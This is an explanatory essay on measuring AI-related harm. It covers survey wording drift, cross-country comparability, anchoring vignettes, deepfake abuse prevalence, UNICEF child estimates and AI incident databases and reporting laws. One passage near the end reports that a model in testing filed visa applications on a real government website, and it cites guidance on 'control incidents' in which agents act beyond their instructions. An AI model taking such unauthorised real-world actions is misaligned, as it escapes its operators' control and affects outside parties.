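*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. But in 2024, Pew asked people whether they had ever used a chatbot only if they had heard at least a little about chatbots, a condition it dropped in 2026. The 2024 figures for users and non-users add up to 99% of all adults, so Pew evidently counted the people it did not ask as non-users.

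The old filter would have missed anyone who used a chatbot without knowing the word for it. There can't have been enough of them to explain a rise of 16 percentage points. If the filter had removed 10% of adults and a fifth of those were users, dropping it would have added two points. Pew's figures for ChatGPT, which had a similar filter, also suggest a real increase. They rose by 11 points between 2024 and 2025, when the wording stayed the same, and by 10 points the following year, when it changed. Asking a random group the old question in 2026 would have shown how much of the rise came from the new wording.

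The same filter would distort a measure of harm more. Suppose AI harms 2% of adults every year, whether or not they have heard of it. If 70% of adults pass the filter in the first survey and 95% in a later one, measured prevalence rises from 1.4% to 1.9%, a 36% increase due entirely to greater awareness.

People can also stop noticing AI as it becomes ordinary. Computer scientists have long complained that people stop calling a technique "AI" once it works reliably, and few people now think of spam filters or route planners as AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots, while another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Someone who follows wrong medical advice from one of these summaries may remember only that she looked it up.

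A survey question that names a type of product can show a change in harm when the total hasn't changed. Suppose wrong AI advice injures 100 people per million each year, 90 of them through chatbots and 10 through search summaries. A few years later the total is still 100, but each product accounts for 50. A question only about chatbots would show a 44% fall in injuries.

Pew's questions about household devices suggest a way around this problem. Pew first asked people whether they had a thermostat, a doorbell or a vacuum cleaner, and then whether it had AI features. The answer to the first question doesn't depend on what anyone thinks AI is. A survey of harm could ask where the advice came from, what was on the screen and which product showed it, and leave analysts to decide whether that product used AI. This approach won't help with software that respondents never see.

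### A fixed core, a rotating module and example cases

A survey could limit all these kinds of drift by keeping a core of questions that describe acts and never mention AI. It might ask whether someone has phoned the respondent pretending to be a relative, whether anyone has made or shared a fake sexual image of them, or whether a lender has refused them credit. The wording, order and reference period of these questions would stay the same every year. Follow-up questions would record what happened and which products were involved, in enough detail for analysts to apply a new definition to old answers.

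Questions about new harms would go in a rotating module after the core questions, so that they couldn't influence the core answers. The NCVS already does something similar, with supplements on subjects such as identity theft and, since the redesign, periodic modules on police performance and community safety. A module on AI agents that make unauthorised purchases might run for two years in a random half of the sample. If the harm proved common enough to measure, the designers could move it into the core. They would then publish totals with and without it, as the British statisticians did with fraud.

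The survey would also repeat a few invented cases in exactly the same words:

> 1. A man gets a phone call from a computer-made copy of his sister's voice, asking for money. He hangs up.
> 2. A boy makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, shows it to one friend and deletes it.
> 3. A summary at the top of a search page gives the wrong dose of a medicine. A woman takes it and feels sick for an afternoon.

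For each case in a fixed set, respondents would say whether the person was harmed and whether AI played a part. A lasting change in the answers would then mean that people's understanding has changed. Every respondent can answer, so this check costs much less than measuring a rare harm. Surveys of 1,000 respondents each could detect a shift of about five percentage points.

The answers can also help to explain a trend. Suppose 2% of people have suffered something that everyone calls harm, and another 15% have had an experience like the second case. If 40% of those people call it harm in the first survey and 60% do in a later one, a general question about harm would give:

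- First survey: 2% + 0.40 × 15% = 8%
- Later survey: 2% + 0.60 × 15% = 11%

If the later survey found 12%, three of the four extra percentage points could come from drift and one from a real increase. This calculation assumes people judge their own experiences the way they judge a stranger's, which they may not. The 15% would have to come from the core questions.

The example cases should come at the end of the interview, so that respondents don't learn from them what to report. Designers should also avoid adding more dramatic cases later. If people judge each case against the others they have just read, a shocking new case could make the old ones seem mild.

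Levari's findings may apply even more directly to the analysts who classify incident reports, because they judge hundreds of cases in a row. A survey could mix old reports, with the dates removed, into each new batch. If analysts in 2030 classify 30% more of the 2027 reports as AI harms than their predecessors did, the survey can use that ratio to convert between the two groups' counts.

Even a fixed core of questions will become outdated. A question about phone calls will miss fraud that moves to video, and designers will eventually have to rewrite it and run both versions side by side to estimate a conversion factor. For a rare harm, that estimate will be imprecise. Suppose 5,000 people answer each version, and 50 report being victims under the old wording and 65 under the new. The conversion factor is 1.3, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.9. Designers would do better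 to make their changes together, with an overlap of several years, than to improve a question or two every year.

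## Comparing countries and cultures

When a questionnaire's wording changes between years, researchers can correct for the change by running the old and new versions side by side and randomly assigning people to one or the other. They can't randomly assign people to a nationality, so when they compare countries they have to look for other signs that an answer means the same thing in both places.

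### Why one country's rate may be higher

A country may report more of a harm because more of its people suffer it, because more victims are willing to say so, or because people there count milder events. It may also have used a different survey method. An invented example shows how the first three can mislead when the method is the same:

| | Suffered the harm | Victims who think the question covers it | Of those, willing to say so | Reported rate |
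|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4% | 90% | 90% | 3.2% |
| Country B | 6% | 60% | 70% | 2.5% |

Country B has 50% more harm than country A but reports less of it, so nobody could discover the difference from the reported rates alone.

Trends are safer to compare than levels, provided that people's habits of answering stay the same in both countries.

### High rates in the Nordic countries

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns a survey that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights published in 2014, based on interviews with about 42,000 women in the 28 countries then in the EU. On average, 33% said they had experienced physical or sexual violence since age 15. The rate was 52% in Denmark, 47% in Finland and 46% in Sweden, but 19% in Poland. Researchers call the high Nordic rates the Nordic paradox because these countries usually rank near the top for gender equality.

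The agency suggested several explanations. Women in more equal societies may find it easier to talk about violence. They may also face more risk, because more of them work outside the home and go out in the evening. Drinking habits and general levels of violent crime differ too.

The interviewers asked about acts such as slapping, pushing and beating, so different understandings of the word "violence" can't explain much of the gap. The questions on sexual harassment left more to the respondent's judgement. Some were about comments or staring that had made her feel offended or intimidated, and a remark that offends one woman may seem ordinary to another. The reported harassment rate was 81% in Sweden and 24% in Bulgaria.

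A second EU-wide survey, with interviews between 2020 and 2024, again found the highest rates of violence in Finland and Sweden. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a lasting difference between countries in people's willingness to talk about violence would produce the same result in both surveys.

### The limits of a standard questionnaire

The International Crime Victims Survey, which began in 1989, was an attempt to make national crime rates comparable. Its organisers asked people in every country the same questions about common crimes such as burglary, robbery and car theft, so that differences in criminal law and police recording would not affect the results. They also accounted for some differences in exposure. For example, a country with more bicycles will have more bicycle thefts, so they calculated theft rates for bicycle owners as well as for the whole population.

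The survey reached about 80 countries over six rounds. The organisers could standardise the questions more easily than the interviews. In most rich countries interviewers telephoned people, while in many poorer ones they visited homes, often only in the main city. If cities have more crime, surveying only the main city exaggerates a country's crime relative to countries surveyed as a whole. Response rates also varied, and samples of one or two thousand people contained few victims of the rarer crimes.

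Translation can't solve the harder problem either. A faithful translation of "assault" still leaves respondents to decide whether a shove in a bar counts.

### Levels of measurement invariance

Statisticians can test for measurement invariance, the condition that people with the same experience answer alike, when a survey has several questions about the same thing, such as how badly a sexual deepfake has affected a girl's life. Suppose three questions, each scored from 0 to 10, ask how much she dreads school, how badly she sleeps and how far she avoids posting photographs. A simple model of each answer is:

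answer = starting point + slope × true severity + random error

The starting point is the typical answer of someone with a severity of zero, and the slope is how much the answer rises with each extra point of severity. Statisticians distinguish three levels of invariance:

- **Configural invariance:** the same questions belong together in each country. This fails if bad sleep goes with dread of school in one country but mostly reflects noisy housing in another.
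- **Metric invariance:** the slopes are also equal. Analysts can then compare relationships, such as whether more severe abuse leads to more missed school days.
- **Scalar invariance:** the starting points are equal as well. Only then can analysts safely compare the countries' average scores.

For the question about photographs, the starting point in country A is 1 and the slope is 0.8, so a girl with a severity of 5 answers 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. In country B the slope is the same but the starting point is 3, because many girls there avoid posting photographs anyway. A girl with the same severity answers 7. The question has metric but not scalar invariance, so country B would wrongly appear to have worse abuse.

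To test for this, analysts fit the model once with separate slopes and starting points for each country and again with equal ones. If the second version fits the data much worse, the answers aren't fully comparable. Analysts can sometimes still compare countries by letting the slopes and starting points for one or two faulty questions differ between countries and relying on the other questions.

Enrique Gracia, Manuel Martín-Fernández and colleagues applied such tests to the EU survey's questions on partner violence. In 2019 they compared Sweden with Spain, found the questions comparable, and concluded that Swedish women really had higher average levels of physical and sexual partner violence. This is good evidence that the difference was not caused by one or two questions working differently in Swedish and Spanish.

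An invariance test can find a question that behaves differently from the others, but it can't detect a bias that affects all of them alike. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence against a general difference in candour. Suppose women in country B understate everything, so that each of their three answers is two points too low. The answers still rise and fall together as they do in country A. If each answer rises by 0.8 points for every point of true severity, the model will underestimate severity in country B by 2.5 points, and the test will show no problem.

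### An anchoring vignette, step by step

With anchoring vignettes, all respondents rate the same invented people as well as themselves, and analysts use the ratings of the invented people to work out how each respondent uses the scale. Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in political science in 2004. In their data, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. The order reversed when the researchers compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the invented people.

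For AI harm, a survey could ask how badly AI-made fakes or scams had harmed the respondent in the past year, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). It would then ask for a rating of three invented people on the same scale:

> 1. Ana gets a call from someone using a copy of her brother's voice to ask for money. She hangs up.
> 2. Ben gets the same kind of call and loses a week's wages.
> 3. Carla's colleagues share a fake nude video of her, and she leaves her job.

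Two respondents, Maria and Jin, both give themselves a 3:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Jin | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Maria puts herself between Ben and Carla, while Jin puts himself between Ana and Ben. Analysts can replace each original answer with one of seven positions: below Ana (1), level with Ana (2), between Ana and Ben (3), level with Ben (4), between Ben and Carla (5), level with Carla (6) and above Carla (7). Maria's new score is 5 and Jin's is 3, which suggests that the harm to Maria was worse, although their original answers were identical.

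The method assumes that people judge themselves by the same standard they apply to the invented cases, and that the cases mean the same thing to everyone. The second assumption is doubtful for Carla's case. In a place where her family might disown her over the video, she suffers a greater harm, so a higher rating there may reflect real consequences rather than a lower threshold, in which case rescaling would remove a real difference. Cases about money raise a similar problem, which is why Ben loses a week's wages rather than a fixed sum.

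Vignettes also don't detect harm that respondents hide. If Jin had lost his savings and was hiding it, his ratings of Ana, Ben and Carla would not show it. Vignettes correct only for differences in respondents' thresholds, so surveys that use them also need to let people answer privately.

### Sexual images in ten countries

Few international surveys have asked about AI harm that people experienced themselves. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and about two in five said they had experienced or observed negative outcomes from AI. That wording combines victims with witnesses, so the result can't be used to compare how many people AI has harmed in each country.

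Sexual images are the best-studied case. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, reported a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries from May and June 2023. The polling company YouGov recruited at least 1,600 people per country from its own panels, using quotas for age, gender and region. The survey predates many of today's image and video tools.

Overall, 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims of deepfake pornography since they turned 18. This figure counts anyone who reported at least one of three acts: someone making such material of them (1.2%), posting or sending it (1.3%), or threatening to (1.2%). It covers respondents' whole adult lives, so it isn't an annual rate.

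The deepfake video estimate counted only respondents who reported a digitally altered sexual image and then, in follow-up questions, said that it was a video and that the video was a deepfake. It left out still pictures and anyone who answered "don't know" to the last question. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) analysed the same survey and found that 8.0% of respondents reported that someone had created a digitally altered sexual image of them, by any method. Only about one in seven of these cases counted as a deepfake video.

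*Behind the Deepfake* (2024) describes a 2019 survey by Flynn and colleagues of 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, in which 11.3% said someone had created a deepfake or digitally altered image of them. This figure should be compared with the 8.0% rather than the 1.2%, because the 8.0% also includes ordinary photo editing. The remaining gap could come from the different countries and age groups, so it doesn't show that the abuse became rarer.

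Australia had the highest rate of deepfake victimization in the 2023 survey, at 3.7%, followed by South Korea at 3.1% and Mexico at 2.9%. With about 1,600 people per country, the margin of error on the Australian figure is nearly one percentage point, so the order of these three could be due to chance. Belgium had the lowest rates. About the same share of Australians (33%) and Belgians (32%) knew at least a little about deepfake pornography, so awareness doesn't explain the difference between the two countries. False reports might explain part of the difference, because careless answering may be more common on some national panels than on others.

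### Image-based abuse more broadly

The 2025 paper covers five acts: taking a sexual image of someone without permission, digitally creating one, stealing one, threatening to share one and sharing one. More victims mean better precision, and the differences between countries are clearer:

| Country | Women | Men | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 29.4% | 29.9% | 29.8% |
| Australia | 22.5% | 26.6% | 24.5% |
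| United States | 23.8% | 24.8% | 24.2% |
| South Korea | 24.0% | 13.6% | 18.8% |
| Spain | 18.7% | 18.6% | 18.7% |
| Denmark | 16.2% | 18.7% | 17.6% |
| France | 15.1% | 18.2% | 16.7% |
| Belgium | 13.4% | 18.4% | 15.9% |
| Netherlands | 13.5% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| Poland | 12.5% | 14.6% | 13.6% |

The combined rate was 22.6%, but seven of the ten countries fell well below that. Umbach and colleagues weighted the countries by population, so the United States and Mexico dominate the combined rate. A simple average of the ten national rates is 19.5%.

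The researchers suggest that Europeans' more relaxed attitudes to nudity may make sexual images less useful as a weapon, and that earlier sex education may help. They found that two international measures of gender inequality did not predict rates of abuse. Several countries with strong laws also had high rates, but governments may have passed those laws because the abuse was common, so the high rates don't show that the laws fail.

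Age is a simpler partial explanation. About a third of adults under 35 reported abuse, roughly twice the rate among older adults. If the rates were 33% and 16% in every country, a country where 45% of adults are under 35 would have an overall rate of 23.7%, compared with 20.3% in a country where 25% are. Mexico has a much younger population than the European countries, so some of the gap between them would remain even if Mexicans and Danes of the same age faced the same risk. Comparing people of the same age would remove this effect.

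The European results also allow a rough check on the Nordic paradox. If Danish, Dutch and French women were simply more willing than Spanish women to disclose abuse, they should report more image-based abuse too:

| Country | Women reporting physical or sexual violence, 2014 EU survey | Women reporting image-based sexual abuse, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 52% | 16.2% |
| Netherlands | 45% | 13.5% |
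| France | 44% | 15.1% |
| Belgium | 36% | 13.4% |
| Spain | 22% | 18.7% |
| Poland | 19% | 12.5% |

Spain moves from second lowest to highest, although its lead over Denmark in the second column is within sampling error. This change suggests that researchers shouldn't correct a survey of AI harm with a fixed "candour factor" for each country taken from a survey on another subject. It doesn't prove that the older gap was real, because the EU survey used interviewers, whereas the 2023 respondents answered online, where reluctance to speak may matter less.

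Differences between survey methods can be as large as differences between countries. An earlier study of Australians aged 16 to 64 found that 35.2% had experienced image-based sexual abuse, almost 11 percentage points above the 2023 survey's figure for Australia. That difference is about as large as the gap between Australia and Poland in the 2023 survey. For sharing images without consent, the 2023 survey's figure for Australia was higher, at 15.9%, compared with 11.0% in a study by the country's online safety regulator.

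Willingness to take part may also have differed between countries. Respondents learned the topic at the start and could leave. Of those who qualified, 89% finished the survey in Australia but only 71% in Belgium. If a third of the Belgians who left had been victims, the Belgian rate would be about 21% instead of 15.9%. There is no direct evidence for this, and people also abandon surveys out of boredom.

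### How UNICEF reached 1.2 million children

UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (February 2026) reported that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries said sexual deepfakes had been made from their images in the past year. UNICEF ran the study with INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network of organisations against the sexual exploitation of children. In each country, interviewers surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 parents or caregivers. The samples covered 91% to 100% of each country.

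So some 11,000 children took part, and the 1.2 million is a projection from their answers. For each country, the calculation is:

children affected = population aged 12 to 17 × share who use the internet × share of those surveyed who said yes

*Through Children's Eyes* (2026), from UNICEF's research office, Innocenti, gives national figures for nine countries, which total 1.1 million children. Children were asked how often in the past year "someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". Any answer except "never", including "rarely", counted as yes.

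In Brazil, 3% said yes. The published figures imply about 16.7 million internet users of that age, so the estimate is 16.7 million × 0.03, or about 500,000 children. The last column below shows roughly how many children each "yes" represents, assuming exactly 1,000 equally weighted respondents.

| Country | Said yes | Estimated children affected | Children represented by each yes |
|---|---|---|---|
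| North Macedonia | 4.3% | 5,277 | 120 |
| Dominican Republic | 4.1% | 47,364 | 1,200 |
| Brazil | 3.0% | 501,666 | 16,700 |
| Colombia | 2.2% | 95,968 | 4,400 |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 179,625 | 12,800 |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 280,468 | 23,400 |
| Armenia | 0.6% | 1,195 | 200 |
| Serbia | 0.6% | 2,254 | 380 |
| Montenegro | 0.4% | 195 | 50 |

Brazil, Pakistan and Mexico account for 86% of the total, based on about 56 children who said yes. If one Pakistani child answered yes by mistake, the estimate rose by about 23,000.

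UNICEF also said that the rate in some countries was 1 in 25, or 4%, and gave no margin of error. For a simple random sample of 1,000 children, it is:

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000) = 0.012

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8% to 5.2%. Household surveys usually choose several homes in the same neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to resemble each other, which makes estimates less precise. If this doubled the variance, the range would be 2.3% to 5.7%.

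The same method gives a range of about 0.9 to 1.4 million for the nine-country total, or 0.7 to 1.5 million with double the variance. These ranges cover only sampling error. The nine countries have about 59 million internet users aged 12 to 17, so if one unaffected child in 200 wrongly said yes, nearly 300,000 of the 1.1 million reports would be false. The total could also be too low because, as UNICEF Innocenti points out, many children never learn that someone has made a fake image of them. "At least 1.2 million" allows for the children who don't know but not for false reports or sampling error, so "roughly a million, by children's own accounts" would be easier to defend.

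### What the UNICEF data can compare

The rate in North Macedonia was about ten times that in Montenegro. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, but a difference in how children answer could. UNICEF Innocenti warns readers not to rank countries, because the rates depend on stigma, awareness of abuse and comfort in talking about it, and a higher rate may mean that children find it easier to speak. The warning is right, but the same report encourages such comparisons by showing regional averages, from 8% in four European and Central Asian countries to 27% in six African ones.

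Those regional figures cover seven kinds of sexual exploitation and abuse through digital technology and don't include AI-made images. They also combine interviews from different years. The African interviews date mainly from 2020 and 2021, and the European ones from 2024 and 2025.

How a survey defines harm also affects its results. INTERPOL's *Disrupting Harm* reported that in the 13 countries of the project's first round, between 1% and 20% of children had experienced "clear" online sexual exploitation and abuse in the previous year. In the 2026 report, the range for 12 of those countries is 6% to 43%. The figures are probably higher because the newer measure uses a wider definition that includes receiving unwanted sexual images, the most common experience in every country.

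Comparisons between countries can also mislead because every rate is a share of children who use the internet. On the seven-item measure, the rates are similar in Ethiopia (29%) and Kenya (27%). But the published figures imply that Ethiopia has 3.3 million young internet users and Kenya has 4.8 million, even though Ethiopia's population is more than twice Kenya's. Measured as a share of all children, Ethiopia's rate must be less than half of Kenya's.

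Comparing answers to two questions within each country can reveal where they may not mean the same thing. In Brazil, 2.8% of children said someone had shared sexual images of them without permission, and 3.0% reported an AI-made fake. The figures were 1.6% and 1.4% in Mexico, but 0.1% and 1.2% in Pakistan. Fakes may really be more common than the sharing of real images in Pakistan, because fewer real images exist to share. Alternatively, children may be more willing to report fakes, because they can do so without admitting that they ever posed for a picture, which may be much harder to admit in a conservative society. If so, the question about real images undercounts Pakistani children more than the question about fakes does. An invariance test could detect this kind of difference, and interviews with children about how they understood each question could help explain it.

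### Groups within one country

The same problem arises between groups who share a country and a language. In early crime surveys, people with more education often reported more assaults than people with less. This was probably because they saw less violence, so they remembered a shove and thought it worth mentioning. Few criminologists concluded that graduates experienced more violence.

A survey can also work well for the majority but badly for a minority. Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys in which one organisation found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another found 6%, though results for the white majority did not differ in this way. Testing a questionnaire on the whole population would not have revealed the fault. The same review found that 38 of 44 papers on public surveys about AI described no feedback from participants at the design stage, and that 11 had no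 author from the countries they studied.

In the ten-country survey, South Korean women were 1.8 times as likely as South Korean men to report image-based abuse. In the other nine countries, the gap was small or men were more likely to report it. Women in South Korea may really face more of this abuse, but the sample also contained an unusually high share of bisexual people. Umbach and colleagues think people uncomfortable with sexual topics may have declined to take part, and that this may help explain the gap.

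Across all ten countries, the overall rate was almost the same for men (22.7%) and women (22.3%), but men were about twice as likely to say someone had made a deepfake of them (1.6% against 0.7%). Men may be targeted more often for sexual blackmail. They may also be more likely to find out about a deepfake, since a blackmailer has to contact his victim and someone who makes a fake for his friends does not. Careless answers could also contribute, because men more often reported making deepfakes too, and people who click yes at random would raise both figures.

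Men and women were victims in equal numbers, but female victims were 1.7 times as likely as male victims to report damage to their mental health, and male victims were more likely to say they had found the experience funny or flattering. A survey that counted acts would therefore find no gap between the sexes, while one that counted only people who felt harmed would find more female victims. Some of that difference may arise because men are less willing to admit distress. One Mexican man said he had told nobody "so as not to be seen as weak", and a man who feels that way may also tick "no harm" on a form.

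## Combining surveys with incident databases and other records

A woman who loses money to a caller using a cloned voice might appear in a survey, her bank's fraud files and an AI incident database, or in none of them. Each source misses different people, so researchers can compare sources to estimate how many each one misses. To do that, they need to know how a case gets into each source.

### From the victim to the database

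Mengesha and colleagues describe a harm's route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognise AI's part in it. Someone then has to make a record that survives, and that record has to reach a person who reports it. Finally, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Many cases are never reported, because victims may not realise that AI was involved or may tell nobody. Journalists cover only some of the rest. They will report a town's first voice-cloning scam but probably not its fiftieth, so a database could show a harm levelling off when it has only become too common to be news. Mengesha and colleagues think a case is most likely to be recorded if it is sudden and dramatic and its victim is vocal, well-resourced and English-speaking. As an example of a case that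 would be missed, they describe a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces it without anyone having identified the problem.

News reports also omit facts that a database needs. The developer is unknown in more than a third of the AI Incident Database's incidents since 2023 (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that a story about a scam on Facebook will mention Meta but usually not the tool the scammers used.

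Even a published story may never reach the database, which depends on people submitting articles, mostly ones they happened to read. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, or about 40 each. If a few of these people stopped submitting articles, recorded incidents could fall while harm was rising.

Editors of incident databases must decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear exactly when the algorithm came into use, and the harm has no clear end date because many children went into foster care. A single entry for the whole scandal hides the number of victims, but separate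 entries for every family could far outnumber the other entries in the database.

### 1,331 incidents involving children

How many incidents a researcher finds depends heavily on which database she searches. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or could plausibly have done so. Of these, 1,143 (85.9%) came from the OECD monitor, 141 (10.6%) from AIAAIC and 47 (3.5%) from the AI Incident Database.

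Database size explains only part of this difference. AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database each have a little under 1,500 entries, yet AIAAIC supplied three times as many cases. Its editors may include more stories about children, or the researchers may have credited it with cases that appeared in both. They removed duplicates, so each case counted for only one database, and the counts don't exactly measure what each database covers.

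A larger database can also be less useful for counting cases. For their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, six of which were individual cases.

Jiao and colleagues' collection is good evidence of the kinds of harm that reach the press. In Almendralejo in Spain, for example, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The collection can't show how common such harms are, and the researchers list reporting bias among its main weaknesses. UNICEF's survey results are uncertain, but they suggest that roughly a million children in nine countries had a sexual deepfake made of them in a single year. The collection contains only 1,331 incidents,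 even though it covers several years and every kind of AI harm to children.

### Why companies and governments share little

Companies know about many harms that never make the news. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains why so little of this knowledge becomes public. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and expected companies and governments to contribute to a shared pool of records, but they mostly have not done so in the eight years since he began work on it.

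McGregor blames the law more than secrecy for its own sake. A plaintiff has to prove harm to win damages, and a company's own account of what went wrong could be the best evidence available. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. A company that writes a candid report on a chatbot's role in a suicide may have to give it to the family's lawyers. Companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information but aren't labeled as records of harm.

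Governments would find it politically difficult to keep an official list of people whom AI products have hurt, because it would expose powerful companies to lawsuits. Businesses broadly accept official lists of security flaws, since everyone gains when someone fixes a flaw, so McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents and add other harms later. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability.

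This advice is realistic, but it would do little to help measure harm to the public. A register of security incidents would leave out sexual deepfakes, bad medical advice and wrongly refused benefits, and companies may never share the lessons their lawyers have filtered. Other industries have tried to avoid the conflict between learning and accountability by separating them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems serve both purposes, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They suggest building a separate system for each.

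### Reporting duties at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents, one for companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" and one for high-risk systems, such as software that assesses people for loans or benefits. The authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists incident reporting among these rules, and the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems.

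Some of these reports will go to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act's reporting duty covered a recent incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face but may not cover future ones. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

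California's law applies to only a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. They must report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, but not everyday harm to individuals. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027.

Congress has not passed a general requirement to report AI incidents. In June 2026, three members of the House introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). It would set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to House Science Committee Republicans' summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. Another bill, introduced a week later, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report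 Dangerous Activity* (2026). In the Senate, Mark Warner proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* to improve the tracking of security and safety incidents. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary guidance. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. An event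 can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

A victimization survey cannot detect incidents that have no victim, and a register of control incidents would omit harm from a deepfake app that worked as its maker intended. Neither current law nor the federal guidance would create a record of an ordinary voice-cloning fraud, so for now researchers will have to compare surveys mainly with databases built from news reports.

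### What each source gives the other

Survey designers can use incident databases to find harms to ask about, including some that few of them would have thought of. Jiao and colleagues describe a 2025 case at a school near Baltimore, where armed police handcuffed a student after an AI weapons detector flagged a bag of crisps as a gun. One such entry is enough to justify a question about false alarms, even though it doesn't show how often they happen. Databases also include deaths, which a survey of victims misses because people who died can't respond.

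Surveys can estimate how many people were exposed to a harm, which is the denominator needed to calculate its rate. Mengesha and colleagues tried to judge whether several harms were becoming more or less frequent relative to people's exposure to them. They couldn't do this for deepfake scams or cyberattacks, because attackers don't publish how many people they target. For voice-cloning fraud, they had to use a rough stand-in for that number. Researchers can ask all survey respondents whether a caller has pretended to be a relative, which lets them count the people who hung up as well as those who paid.

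A survey can also measure what share of victims told their bank, the police, a journalist or nobody. The answers help explain why a database contains so few cases.

### One fraud in 1,250

Suppose a survey implies that there were 50,000 voice-cloning frauds in a country in one year, and a database holds 40 from the same country and year:

50,000 ÷ 40 = 1,250

The database recorded one fraud in 1,250. The table shows one invented way in which 50,000 cases could shrink to 40.

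| Step | Share that gets through | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The fraud happens | | 50,000 |
| The victim realises that the voice was a clone | 50% | 25,000 |
| The victim tells a bank, the police or another outsider | 20% | 5,000 |
| A journalist writes about the case | 2% | 100 |
| The database includes it | 40% | 40 |

Survey questions can estimate the shares in the two steps that depend on the victim. For the last step, researchers could search news archives and check what share of the stories they find are in the database. Doubling any one share would double the database's count, even if the number of frauds stayed the same.

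The ratio is reliable only if both numbers count frauds in the same way and over the same period. If the 40 entries describe 200 frauds, because some stories cover all of a gang's victims, the database recorded one fraud in 250. If sampling error means the true total could be anywhere from 30,000 to 70,000, the ratio could be anywhere from one in 750 to one in 1,750, counting each entry as one fraud. False yes answers would inflate the survey's total and make the database seem less complete than it is. The two sources may also place the same fraud in different years, because a newspaper may report a December fraud the following March.

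The multiplier of 1,250 isn't valid for the database's other counts. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car, for example, is far more likely to make the news than a fraud, so the same multiplier would greatly overstate the number of crashes. The ratio is more useful for tracking one harm over time. If the database held 80 frauds the next year and the survey still implied 50,000, the extra entries would probably come from better coverage.

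Incident reporting can achieve better coverage than this. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7%. However, pilots and airports have professional reasons to report these collisions that a fraud victim may not have.

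### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Researchers can sometimes estimate a total without a survey by checking how much two incomplete lists overlap. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and check what share is marked.

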